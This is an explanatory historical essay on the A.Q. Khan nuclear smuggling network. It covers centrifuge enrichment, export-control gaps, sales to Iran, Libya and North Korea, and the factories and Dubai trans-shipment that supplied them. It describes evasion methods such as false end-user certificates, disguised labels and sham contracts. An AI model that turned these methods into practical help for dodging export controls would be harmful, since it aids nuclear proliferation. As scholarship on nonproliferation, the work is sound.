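# The break-up of the A.Q. Khan nuclear network, the Proliferation Security Initiative, and what they suggest for AI

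## What was the Khan network?

The Khan network was a group of engineers, traders and workshops around Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who ran his country's uranium-enrichment laboratory from 1976 to 2001. Khan and his partners sold the laboratory's technology abroad, and their known customers were Iran, North Korea and Libya. The trade lasted from 1987 until late 2003, when the United States and Britain stopped a cargo of parts on its way to Libya and the Libyan government renounced its weapons programmes. The network grew out of the buying operation for Pakistan's own bomb but became a business in its own right. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that dealt with Khan. He described a loose set of suppliers and intermediaries in various countries, some of whom started deals without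 prompting from Khan.

### Enrichment and the centrifuge

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a uranium bomb needs metal that is mostly uranium-235. Raising that share, called enrichment, is difficult because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ only slightly in mass. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, call the production of nuclear explosive material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. A bomb can also be made with plutonium from spent reactor fuel, as Crail explains in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*, but Khan's business was uranium.

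A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium in gaseous form at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links thousands of them in chains called cascades. Uranium enriched to around 5 per cent uranium-235 can fuel a power station. The same machines can enrich it further to make weapons material, as the BBC journalist Gordon Corera explained in *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). A government can therefore build a centrifuge plant and say, with some plausibility, that it wants electricity.

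A plant with 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, Pakistan's second model, needs about a million parts, because each machine has roughly 100 different components. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could make about 250 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs. Many of the parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. The journalist Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute, a think tank, gives the example of the inverter, which steadies the electric current in spinning mills and, with the right specifications, also drives centrifuges. A crate of inverters looks like ordinary industrial equipment to a customs officer, and whether the shipment is dangerous depends on the buyer.

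### The controls of the time

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states renounce nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear activities. Iran and Libya had joined the treaty, but Pakistan, like India and Israel, had not, so the treaty's ban on sharing weapons technology did not apply to it. The Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* traces Khan's success to this loophole. Inspections were also limited, because IAEA inspectors mainly checked the activities that governments declared, and their traditional methods were poor at detecting undeclared ones.

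Export controls, national rules that require a licence to send listed goods or knowledge abroad, were supposed to catch the trade earlier. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) dossier *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) recounts how supplier states tightened these rules after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The states came to coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was voluntary and had limited membership. Malaysia was not a member, although its factories could make centrifuge parts. South Africa and Turkey were members but enforced their own laws badly. Albright and Hinderstein point out that membership made matters worse in these two countries, because companies there could buy from other member states with almost no check on how the goods would be used. Until 2004, no international rule required every state to have export controls.

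### From Urenco to Kahuta

Khan came from Bhopal in British India, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and went to Europe in 1961 to study. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Within a week he was inside the enrichment plant at Almelo, with his employers' consent but without official clearance, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year Urenco's Dutch partner gave him German centrifuge designs to translate and left him alone with them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

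Khan and his supporters reject the word theft and say he simply learned a great deal. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence of nuclear espionage in 1983. An appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not renew the charges.

The supplier list mattered at least as much as the drawings, since Pakistan lacked the industry to make centrifuges on its own. Khan and his associates took Urenco's drawings to its suppliers and offered more than the asking price. Bhutto gave him a separate laboratory in July 1976, and its plant at Kahuta, outside Islamabad, enriched uranium for the first time in April 1978. Khan later claimed that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade material by 1982, a date the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports only as his claim.

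Khan's network turned from buying to selling in the mid-1980s. His laboratory was replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the faster P-2, both adapted from Urenco designs, which left him with surplus P-1 machines. He also had partners who already knew how to buy and ship more. The IISS dossier chapter *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* traces the export business to that surplus, though it allows that Iran and Libya may have approached the network first. Laufer reports that Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed.

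Money is a better explanation for the partners' involvement than for Khan's. He received less than a quarter of Iran's first payment, and Corera thinks European businessmen largely drove that deal. Khan could have grown rich from kickbacks on Pakistan's own programme with far less risk. Corera puts more weight on Khan's resentment of a system in which a few states kept the bomb and denied it to others.

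### The known customers

The evidence is best for Libya, which opened its programme to inspectors. It is thinner for Iran, which answered questions piecemeal over several years, and poor for North Korea.

Iran was the network's first customer. The head of its atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about the purchase in February 1987 and had his endorsement within a week, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2007). The network's one-page handwritten offer ranged from a sample centrifuge to materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran reportedly paid $3 million. It says it took only drawings and some components of two dismantled centrifuges, which the IAEA found consistent with its other information. Iran also received a 15-page document on casting uranium metal, which the agency's director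 general linked to making weapons components. Iran says it never asked for this document, but the IISS doubts this, given what else has emerged about the offers.

In 1993 the network made a bigger sale, of designs and components for 500 P-1 centrifuges. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of what reached Iran between 1994 and 1996. The components were poor quality, and in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of the P-2 centrifuge as compensation. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, Khan's chief lieutenant in Dubai, told the IAEA that three complete P-2s also went to Iran in 1997, but by November 2007 the agency had no credible evidence that any had arrived.

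Khan's earliest known offer went to Libya. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) records that he met Libyan officials in January 1984 and that they decided the technology was beyond them. A second round of talks led to a deal and a delivery of some designs and components in January 1991. The United Nations embargo of 1992 interrupted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya renewed contact in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more.

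Libya's next order was far larger. After two sample P-2 machines arrived in September 2000, it asked for 5,000, then 10,000, along with everything needed to run them, and the network contracted the work out to firms in several countries. Parts began to arrive in quantity in December 2002, but the rotors never came, so Libya could not complete any of the machines it had ordered. It did obtain about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had acted on the documents. Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone. Even this well-documented case had to be corrected, because Libya at first said its dealings with Khan began in 1995 and disclosed the earlier ones only after members of the network had told inspectors about them.

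Khan's dealings with North Korea developed alongside a missile trade that began in 1992. He visited the country at least 13 times, and the nuclear transfers probably started around 1997. In 2005 Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, said Khan had sent "probably a dozen" centrifuges, according to AFP's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). VOA reported the same interview as "more than a dozen". A dozen centrifuges is far too few to make much bomb material, but enough to copy. North Korea denied for years that it had a centrifuge programme, but in late 2010 it showed American visitors what looked like a working plant, with machines resembling the P-2 (Pollack, *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, 2012). It is still disputed whether Pakistan paid for its missiles with centrifuges, though Musharraf insisted that it paid with money.

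### Offers, and a possible fourth customer

Iraq either turned Khan down or ran out of time to accept his help. An Iraqi intelligence memo of 6 October 1990 describes a visit from a man who said he spoke for Khan and offered a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq's nuclear scientists suspected a trap but advised asking for a sample. They later told inspectors that none ever came, and the Gulf War began three months after the approach. United Nations inspectors found the papers in 1995. Pakistan and Khan denied the offer, and an inquiry in the 1990s could not determine whether the memo was authentic. The evidence that Khan dealt with Syria is weaker still. President Bashar al-Assad has said he rejected a written offer from Khan in early 2001 and that no meetings took place.

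It is unclear whether the network had another customer. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation, told Pollack that records turned up for shipments that inspectors never found, and that members of the network talked among themselves about "the fourth customer". Pollack suggests it was India, Pakistan's enemy. India's newer centrifuges closely resemble the P-2, and a South African court document names Gerhard Wisser, one of Khan's suppliers, as a supplier to India's enrichment programme too. This evidence is circumstantial, and a middleman could have left much the same evidence by selling the designs a second time without telling Khan.

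### How much did Pakistan's government know?

When Khan confessed on television in February 2004, he said that no official had authorised his sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The IISS dossier's account of the network's end does not take this version at face value, and leaves open how much previous governments knew.

Much about how Pakistan ran its bomb programme makes it believable that Khan traded without his government's knowledge. General Zia ul-Haq, who ruled until his death in 1988, ordered strict secrecy, and only the president could question what Khan imported or exported. The laboratory's security staff reported to Khan himself. After Zia, the president, the army chief and the prime minister competed for power, and it was never clear which of them commanded the nuclear programme. Bhutto's daughter Benazir, as prime minister, set a policy in December 1988 against exporting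 nuclear technology. The IISS found no evidence that anyone gave Khan a clear order to supply Iran. The Libyan deal also suggests that Khan was hiding something from his government. David Albright told Pollack that Khan had to go overseas for the 10,000 machines because people would have noticed such a large production run in his own workshops.

Other testimony suggests that the army was involved. Robert Oakley, then the American ambassador, and Henry Rowen, an American defence official, both said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief after Zia's death, threatened to pass nuclear technology to Iran if Washington cut off arms sales. Several sources say that Beg's successor and Iranian leaders reached an understanding in 1991 to trade nuclear weapons technology for oil, and that Pakistan's political leaders then disowned it. Beg denies authorising any transfer but confirms that Pakistan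 and Iran held serious nuclear talks. Pakistani export rules exempted defence agencies, so a military laboratory could ship goods without a licence. The Arms Control Association quotes Benazir Bhutto as saying that "no Pakistani thought Mr. Khan was acting alone".

Khan himself has accused several generals. He told Ahmad (2008), in *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*, that Pakistani security officials supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean aircraft in 2000. His word is weak evidence by itself, since at various times he has blamed the army, himself and his foreign partners. We can also conclude little from the State Department's March 2003 finding that the facts about North Korea did not warrant sanctions, because Washington then needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda.

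The Pakistani government's involvement probably differed from one customer to the next. Fitzpatrick places its complicity along a spectrum, with the Libyan sales at the private end. Corera thinks that Khan mostly acted alone but that officials had a good idea of the barter with North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein also think the North Korean deal is the one the government most probably knew about or approved. Iran is the hardest case to judge. Generals and politicians certainly discussed giving Iran nuclear help, but nobody has produced an order linking those discussions to the goods that Khan's partners shipped.

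### Timeline

- May 1972: Khan starts work at FDO in the Netherlands.
- December 1975: He returns to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and supplier contacts.
- April 1978: Kahuta enriches uranium for the first time.
- April 1979: The United States cuts off aid to Pakistan over the plant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December soon brings the two governments back together.
- January 1984: Khan offers centrifuge technology to Libya, which declines.
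- 1987: Iran makes its first purchase.
- October 1990: An intermediary offers Iraq a bomb design in Khan's name.
- 1994–96: Iran receives P-1 components and P-2 drawings.
- 1997: Libya receives its first complete centrifuges. Transfers to North Korea probably begin about now.
- May 1998: Pakistan tests nuclear weapons.
- September 2000: Libya receives two P-2 machines and afterwards orders thousands.
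- March 2001: Musharraf removes Khan from his laboratory.
- October 2003: American, British, German and Italian authorities divert the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.
- December 2003: Libya renounces its nuclear weapons programme.
- February 2004: Khan confesses.

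## How did the network make and move its goods?

The parts for Iran's 500 P-1 centrifuges came from machines that Pakistan had retired, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn's summary of a 2004 study by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. Libya ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, far more than leftovers could supply, so the network looked for factories outside Pakistan.

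Libya wanted a turnkey plant, one the seller delivers ready to run. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, point out that normally only states and large corporations can sell one. Khan's partners also offered technical help afterwards. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network.

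### Dividing up the order

No workshop in the network made a whole centrifuge. The network chose each workshop for the materials and machines that a particular part needed. The IAEA traced the goods to firms and individuals in 13 countries, including Japan, Liechtenstein and South Korea. It concluded that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source and that middlemen coordinated the deliveries and subcontracted the manufacturing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, described parts designed in one country, made in a second, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth for use in a fifth.

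Much of the detail comes from Tahir, Khan's lieutenant in Dubai. Malaysian police began investigating him after CIA and MI6 officers approached them in November 2003, and their *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) sets out his account. It needs careful reading because Tahir was describing a scheme he had helped to run, and the police were answering claims about Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a local factory whose owners included the prime minister's son. *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (Bonner and Smith, 2004) reported that the IAEA had confirmed one central item in the account, a delivery of uranium hexafluoride in February 2001.

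The evidence from South Africa is better because two participants later pleaded guilty. The National Prosecuting Authority (2007) announced that Gerhard Wisser, who ran an engineering firm near Johannesburg, had pleaded guilty to seven counts, and Expatica (2008) reported that his design engineer, Daniel Geiges, had admitted five charges. Two earlier newspaper accounts, the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* and the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), drew on court papers and police statements.

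In the table, "alleged" marks a task for which the main evidence is Tahir's statement.

| Place | Firm or person | Task | Later status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Khan's laboratory | Designs, sample machines | Khan pardoned, February 2004 | Albright and Hinderstein |
| UAE | B.S.A. Tahir | Contracts, payments, shipping | Arrested in Malaysia; no trial by March 2006 | Mail & Guardian |
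| UAE | Peter Griffin | Plan and machines for Libya's own workshop (alleged) | No charges by late 2004; denied dealings with Libya | Los Angeles Times |
| Malaysia | SCOPE | Stationary aluminium parts | Police found no breach of the law | Malaysian police |
| Singapore | Bikar Metal | Aluminium bars and tubes | Police said the metal was not a controlled item | Malaysian police |
| Switzerland | Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner | Valves, machine tools, supervision at SCOPE (alleged) | Urs arrested in October 2004 | Albright and Hinderstein |
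| Switzerland | Gotthard Lerch | Parts from South Africa (alleged) | On trial in Germany from March 2006; reportedly denied guilt | Mail & Guardian |
| Turkey | Gunas Jireh, Selim Alguadis | Castings, electrical cabinets, power supplies (alleged) | Network prosecutions under way in Turkey by early 2005 | Albright and Hinderstein |
| South Africa | Tradefin (Johan Meyer) | Piping system | Charges dropped in return for evidence | Los Angeles Times |
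| South Africa | Krisch Engineering (Wisser, Geiges) | Finding Tradefin, correcting drawings | Guilty pleas, 2007 and 2008 | Expatica and the National Prosecuting Authority |
| Spain, Italy | Machine suppliers | Equipment for Libya's own workshop | Spanish investigation open by February 2004 | Bonner and Smith |

### Tahir and the Dubai hub

Tahir, a Sri Lankan, took over his family's computer-trading firm in Dubai, SMB Group, when his father died in 1985. On visits to Pakistan he won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, and through that business he met Khan and his European suppliers. In 1994 or 1995, by his own account, Tahir arranged for two containers of used centrifuges to travel from Pakistan through Dubai to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went to the apartment where Khan stayed on his visits. From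 1997 Tahir went with Khan to meetings with the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai.

Dubai suited the business because goods can pass through its free zone without the usual customs formalities. According to Albright and Hinderstein, a workshop sent its finished parts to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a document that names the supposed final buyer, and the network then repacked the parts and shipped them to Libya. Most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had come this way, some through Dubai more than once.

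Trans-shipment of this kind could keep the final destination out of a supplier's records. Malaysian police found records of SCOPE's deliveries to Dubai, but nothing in the company's files mentioned Libya. Documents did not reliably show who received the goods in Dubai either. A SCOPE delivery note of August 2002 named Gulf Technical Industries, a firm that Griffin had founded, as the recipient, but Urs Tinner had the consignment sent to another company. Four later shipments went to a third company, Aryash Trading. The IAEA also found that some uranium compounds Libya obtained in 2002 for laboratory use came in containers whose labels disguised their nuclear contents.

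Some of the most sensitive goods may have bypassed Dubai. Tahir told police that, according to Khan, uranium hexafluoride and a number of complete centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. This account is second-hand, and the origin of the uranium is in doubt. By 2008 the IAEA had traced the route of the cylinders that held the uranium but could not say where the material came from. In *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), published by the Royal United Services Institute, Daniel Salisbury names North Korea as a supplier of nuclear material to Libya through the network.

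### The SCOPE factory

Tahir first planned to make aluminium components in Turkey with Gunas Jireh, a former Siemens employee. In 2001 he instead took the order to Malaysia, his wife's home country. He gave it to SCOPE, a new subsidiary of the oil and gas services company Scomi Group. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam machined parts for vehicles and other equipment and had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir's order was a single job worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time.

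Griffin wrote a feasibility study on the machinery the factory would need, according to the Malaysian police, but Tahir judged him unsuitable to run the work. Tahir instead chose Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, who became a full-time consultant at SCOPE in April 2002. Urs bought machine tools through his father Friedrich, who had dealt with Khan for decades, and through his brother Marco's company. Friedrich also prepared valves and other components for Libya, Tahir said, and arranged for firms in Europe to send materials to Dubai without holding any stock himself.

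Urs Tinner recommended that SCOPE buy 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. No export control covered the metal, so the purchase worried nobody at the factory. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) names two men in charge of procurement, Tinner and Shamsul Bahrin Rukiban, a Malaysian employee of SCOPE. Rukiban's part in the purchase does not show that he knew what the aluminium was for.

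The staff believed they were making petroleum and gas equipment for a customer in Dubai. Urs Tinner took back each drawing when a component was finished, saying he had to protect trade secrets, and many employees told police that he erased the drawings from the factory's computers. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk from his computer and his personnel file. His behaviour suggests that he had something to hide from his colleagues, but Marco Tinner said that Urs had no information at the time about the end user or the purpose of the goods.

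SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and some of the goods went on towards Libya aboard the *BBC China*. Factory records list 14 types of component, although the police report elsewhere gives 12. None of them were rotating parts. Albright and Hinderstein put SCOPE's share of the components destined for Libya at 15 per cent.

Scomi's officials said they had not known the parts were for a nuclear device or for Libya, and the police accepted this. Malaysia's prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, called the components "generic", according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*. But American and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and would have few uses outside enrichment, according to the Taipei Times (2004).

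Malaysia's nuclear licensing board gave the police an opinion that helps explain the disagreement. Its experts looked at photographs of the seized parts and said that they could belong to many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could assign them a definite use without seeing a significant portion of the assembly. A machinist working on one part was less likely to recognise a centrifuge than a specialist with all the drawings, and Tinner did not leave the drawings lying around. It is therefore plausible that the workers knew nothing. The case that the managers were also unaware is weaker, since the police who cleared them had good reason to protect Malaysia's reputation and relied partly on an opinion based on photographs.

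The police also concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, because Malaysia had none controlling such components. Tahir was still free for the same reason when the police published his statement, as Fox News' *Confessed nuclear black marketeer freed* reported.

### The South African piping system

Wisser told police that he first became involved at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999. The guests included Tahir and Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland who had sold vacuum pumps to Pakistan in the 1980s. Tahir asked whether Wisser's company, Krisch Engineering, could make pipework, which he said was for a refinery in the Emirates. "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," Wisser recalled. He was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the $1 million commission, so he brought in Johan Meyer, who owned an engineering works called Tradefin.

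The charge sheet against Wisser makes the encounter look less accidental. It alleges that he travelled to Dubai in July 1999, some months before the dinner, for technical discussions with Lerch and others. It also alleges that Wisser, Geiges and Meyer had all worked on the apartheid government's nuclear programme. It says Geiges commissioned Meyer in the late 1980s to build part of an enrichment plant for a client that Meyer later found out was Pakistan, which, if true, means the network was returning to a supplier it had used before.

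At Tradefin, Meyer spent three years building the system that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges, connects them and draws off the product. He built it on a factory floor where any visitor could see it. The drawings from Pakistan, a stack 18 inches high, were so bad that he complained to Wisser and called them "the beast". Wisser lent him Geiges to improve them. By May 2003 the steel structure stood two storeys high, and two Arab visitors who called themselves Egyptians spent a week inspecting it. Tradefin then took it apart and packed about 200 tons of equipment into 11 freight containers, in sequence, so that the buyers could reassemble it.

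The Los Angeles Times wrote that the system would have served 1,000 centrifuges, while the Mail & Guardian reported 5,832, citing the charge sheet. The larger figure is probably more accurate, because prosecutors had longer to study the equipment and the IAEA gave the investigation technical help. Even at that capacity, the system would have served little more than half of Libya's 10,000 centrifuges.

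The network planned to ship the containers through Mozambique and drew up a fake contract, signed by a "Professor Tahir", for water-treatment plants in Jordan. The containers never left the country and were still at Tradefin when police raided it in September 2004.

Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he knew he was building part of a nuclear plant. His lawyer said Meyer had worked out that it was for enrichment but not which country would get it. Tahir had refused to meet Meyer and dealt with him through Wisser. Meyer gave the two inspectors a list of questions, including one about the recipient, but got no answers. Wisser and Geiges at first claimed they had thought the equipment was a water purification plant. Wisser later admitted helping to supply enrichment plants in Pakistan and Libya, the Mail & Guardian reported, and he also pleaded guilty to forging documents, according to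 Agence France-Presse.

### Machine Shop 1001

The network also wanted Tradefin to make rotors, the cylinders that spin inside the centrifuges. In late 2000 Gulf Technical Industries sent the factory a specialised lathe to make them. Albright and Hinderstein write that Tradefin tried to make the rotors and failed. Meyer's lawyer said that the work never got going because the right steel was not available in South Africa. The lathe went back to Dubai in December 2001, and American investigators later found it in Libya.

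Libya was also acquiring its own precision workshop, code-named Machine Shop 1001. Most of its equipment came from or through Spain and Italy and travelled via Dubai. Tahir told police that the workshop would make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. In Albright and Hinderstein's reading, it was originally meant only to replace broken centrifuges or add new ones after the network had delivered the first 10,000, and it became a fallback when suppliers had trouble with particular parts. Libya, which had the least experience of making such parts, could therefore have ended up making the hardest component in the order.

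Libya did prepare for such work. According to Bonner and Smith, the IAEA found that Libya had a large stock of the special steel used in P-2 rotors and had sent technicians abroad for training at least three times. Tahir said that Peter Griffin drew up the plan for the workshop, supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice arranged courses in Spain for seven or eight Libyans. Griffin and his son Paul, who ran Gulf Technical Industries after him, said they had no dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

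### Price and quality

Nobody has established exactly how much Libya paid. The CIA believed the price was $100 million. George Tenet, then the agency's director, wrote in his memoirs that when the Americans put this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million. RUSI repeats this anecdote, but there is little other evidence for the figure. Tahir told German investigators that he had handled $85 million, though the total could be higher because Libya could have paid other members of the network directly.

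The factories seem to have received only a small part of the money. SCOPE's contract covered up to 15 per cent of the parts but was worth only 3 or 4 per cent of even the lower price. Wisser said Meyer received 38 million rand, roughly $6 million, for equipment that a South African official valued at $33 million. The comparison is rough, because the network also sent Meyer instruments and materials it had already paid for. Wisser, by contrast, did little more for his commission than make an introduction and provide some supervision. He admitted to receiving a million, but German investigators suspected he had received up to ten times that.

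The goods were often poor. Libya decided that the information it bought from Khan in its first deal was not worth the price. One of the two sample P-2 centrifuges lacked the coating needed to protect it from uranium gas, so it could not enrich anything. Some merchandise was so bad that Khan had to replace it. According to Tahir, Libya also paid for pipes for Machine Shop 1001 that Lerch then failed to obtain in South Africa.

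Libya was also poor at using the centrifuges it bought. It told the IAEA that it had successfully tested a single P-1 centrifuge by October 2000. It then began to install three small cascades but had completed none of them by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans could not even get their centrifuges to work, which is slightly too harsh given the reported test.

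### Which parts of the network could be replaced?

Ordinary machining was the easiest service to replace. Tahir moved the aluminium work from Turkey to Malaysia before it had begun, and he found another supervisor when Griffin did not suit him. Losing a factory like SCOPE would have delayed him and deprived him of any parts in the building, but many other firms could cut aluminium to a drawing. But when Tradefin dropped out, the network seems to have had no other workshop able to make rotors, and thousands of finished casings were useless without them.

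The network originally depended on Khan for its designs. Albright and Hinderstein call its library of drawings and manufacturing manuals the key to its success. By the end, however, other people also held the designs. At Tradefin, South African police found trunks full of designs from Khan's laboratory. The IAEA discovered that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form, and anyone with a copy could pass it on without asking Khan.

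Tahir would have been harder to replace than any manufacturer. The police report describes a loose network without a rigid hierarchy and rejects the idea that it had a head and a deputy head. That description served the interests of Tahir, the obvious candidate for deputy. It is partly true, because the European suppliers had known Khan, and often each other, for years, and nobody could simply give them orders. But the report also says that, in the Libyan project, Tahir found the factory, chose its supervisor and shipped the finished parts. He also paid Meyer. No other middleman is known to have connected so many of the suppliers. Dubai mattered partly because Tahir worked there. The plan to export through Mozambique suggests that the network could use other routes when it had to.

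Suppliers who had been in the business longer tended to know more about the goods. The Malaysian police believed that some suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, realised the parts could be for centrifuges. Newer suppliers could more easily believe a story about oil drilling or water treatment. They also had little reason to question it, because their governments rarely checked exports and the orders paid well. In February 2004, after the seizure became public, SCOPE told reporters that it would have no reason to turn down a similar order.

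## How was the network found, and why was it left running?

In 1975, before Khan left the Netherlands, Dutch officials suspected him of spying. Western governments picked up hints of his sales through the 1980s and 1990s and did little about them. By 2000 the CIA and Britain's MI6 had penetrated the network, but they let it trade for another three years while they worked out who belonged to it. Official inquiries in Britain in 2004 and the United States in 2005 judged the operation a success. Both governments had ordered the inquiries after their intelligence on Iraq's weapons proved badly wrong, and the Khan operation was something the agencies could be proud of.

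### The Dutch suspicions

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, attributes Khan's access to secret German centrifuge designs to a misunderstanding at work. He was cleared only for less sensitive documents. The three Urenco governments had to approve access for anyone from outside their countries, but a Dutch security officer failed to tell their joint committee about Khan and later had to retire over it. Officials also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge technology, although the vetting was not designed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

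Khan carried a writing pad around the production area, and it later emerged that he had asked staff to photograph drawings for him. Plant officials caught him reading secret papers that nobody had asked him to translate, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. The Dutch security service, the BVD, began investigating him, and neighbours told it that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often came to his house. His employers moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan two months later, before the investigation had got far.

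Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation in August 2005. He told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan alone so that it could follow him and learn more. He dated the requests to 1975 and 1986, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Rediff (2005) reported him as saying that the BVD had also asked his ministry not to act. Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* reported that a State Department spokesman declined to discuss "events long in the past".

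Lubbers was speaking thirty years after the event, and his account shifts much of the blame for a Dutch failure to Washington, but he was not the only source. In December 2004 the New York Times had reported two American interventions, the first in the late 1970s, according to the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005). Laufer also dates the first request to the late 1970s. The later date is easier to believe. The British file suggests that governments may not yet have seen Pakistan as a proliferation risk in 1975, and that nobody understood how serious the risk was until 1979. By then American officials knew about Kahuta and had an obvious reason to want Khan watched.

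Khan could still travel to the Netherlands after 1975. He visited a factory that sold Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes, and he and his intermediaries pressed his former colleagues for more information. The head of the BVD approved at least one of his later visits, according to the Dutch Campaign against Arms Trade. According to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an account by the Dutch political party SP, Frits Veerman, who had worked with Khan, warned the BVD that Khan was a spy, but the service already knew.

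By 1979 the affair was no longer secret. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"* presents American records from 1978 and 1979 on Khan's purchases. In December 1979 William Whitelaw, the British home secretary, told Parliament that Britain had raised the affair with its Urenco partners, who had agreed in June to review security (Hansard, 1979). The Dutch government had a secret report from July 1979 on what Khan could have learned. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) revealed that ministers had withheld the part about the newest Dutch centrifuge technology from the Dutch parliament.

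### Clues from the 1980s and 1990s

Western intelligence services kept treating Khan as a buyer. According to Laufer, they apparently did not notice at all that he had started selling, because they believed he was working only on Pakistan's own bomb.

Some of the clues were public. From 1987 Khan's laboratory published technical papers on centrifuges, containing information that the United States and European countries would normally have classified. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the papers may also have served as advertising. In 1999 a Pakistani government advertisement on procedures for nuclear exports listed gas centrifuges among the equipment. Other clues came from intelligence. In the late 1980s German officials looked into possible Pakistani help to Iraq, and perhaps to Iran and North Korea. By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge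 programme. In 1995 inspectors in Iraq found the memo describing an offer in Khan's name.

Albright and Hinderstein blame the United States for putting other priorities ahead of stopping Khan, and successive Pakistani governments for denying everything and obstructing outside investigations. Some of these clues look stronger in hindsight than they were at the time. Nobody could authenticate the Iraqi memo, and an advertisement does not prove a sale. But the suspicion about Iran deserved more attention than it got. Western agencies already had that suspicion when the network shipped components for 500 centrifuges to Iran in the middle of the decade, and stopping that sale would have mattered more than almost anything they did later.

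### Inside the network

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, saw occasional signs during the 1990s that Khan was discussing sales. By early 2000 it was clear that these signs were connected. In April the JIC reported, from an incomplete picture, that enrichment equipment was going to a customer in the Middle East, thought to be Libya, and that evidence linked the supply to Khan. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) of Libya, part of a review ordered by President George W. Bush, found that American intelligence agencies also knew by 2000 that the network was shipping centrifuges to Libya. They later discovered that Khan had supplied Libya's bomb design too. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, credited this discovery to "operational daring", and the details remain classified.

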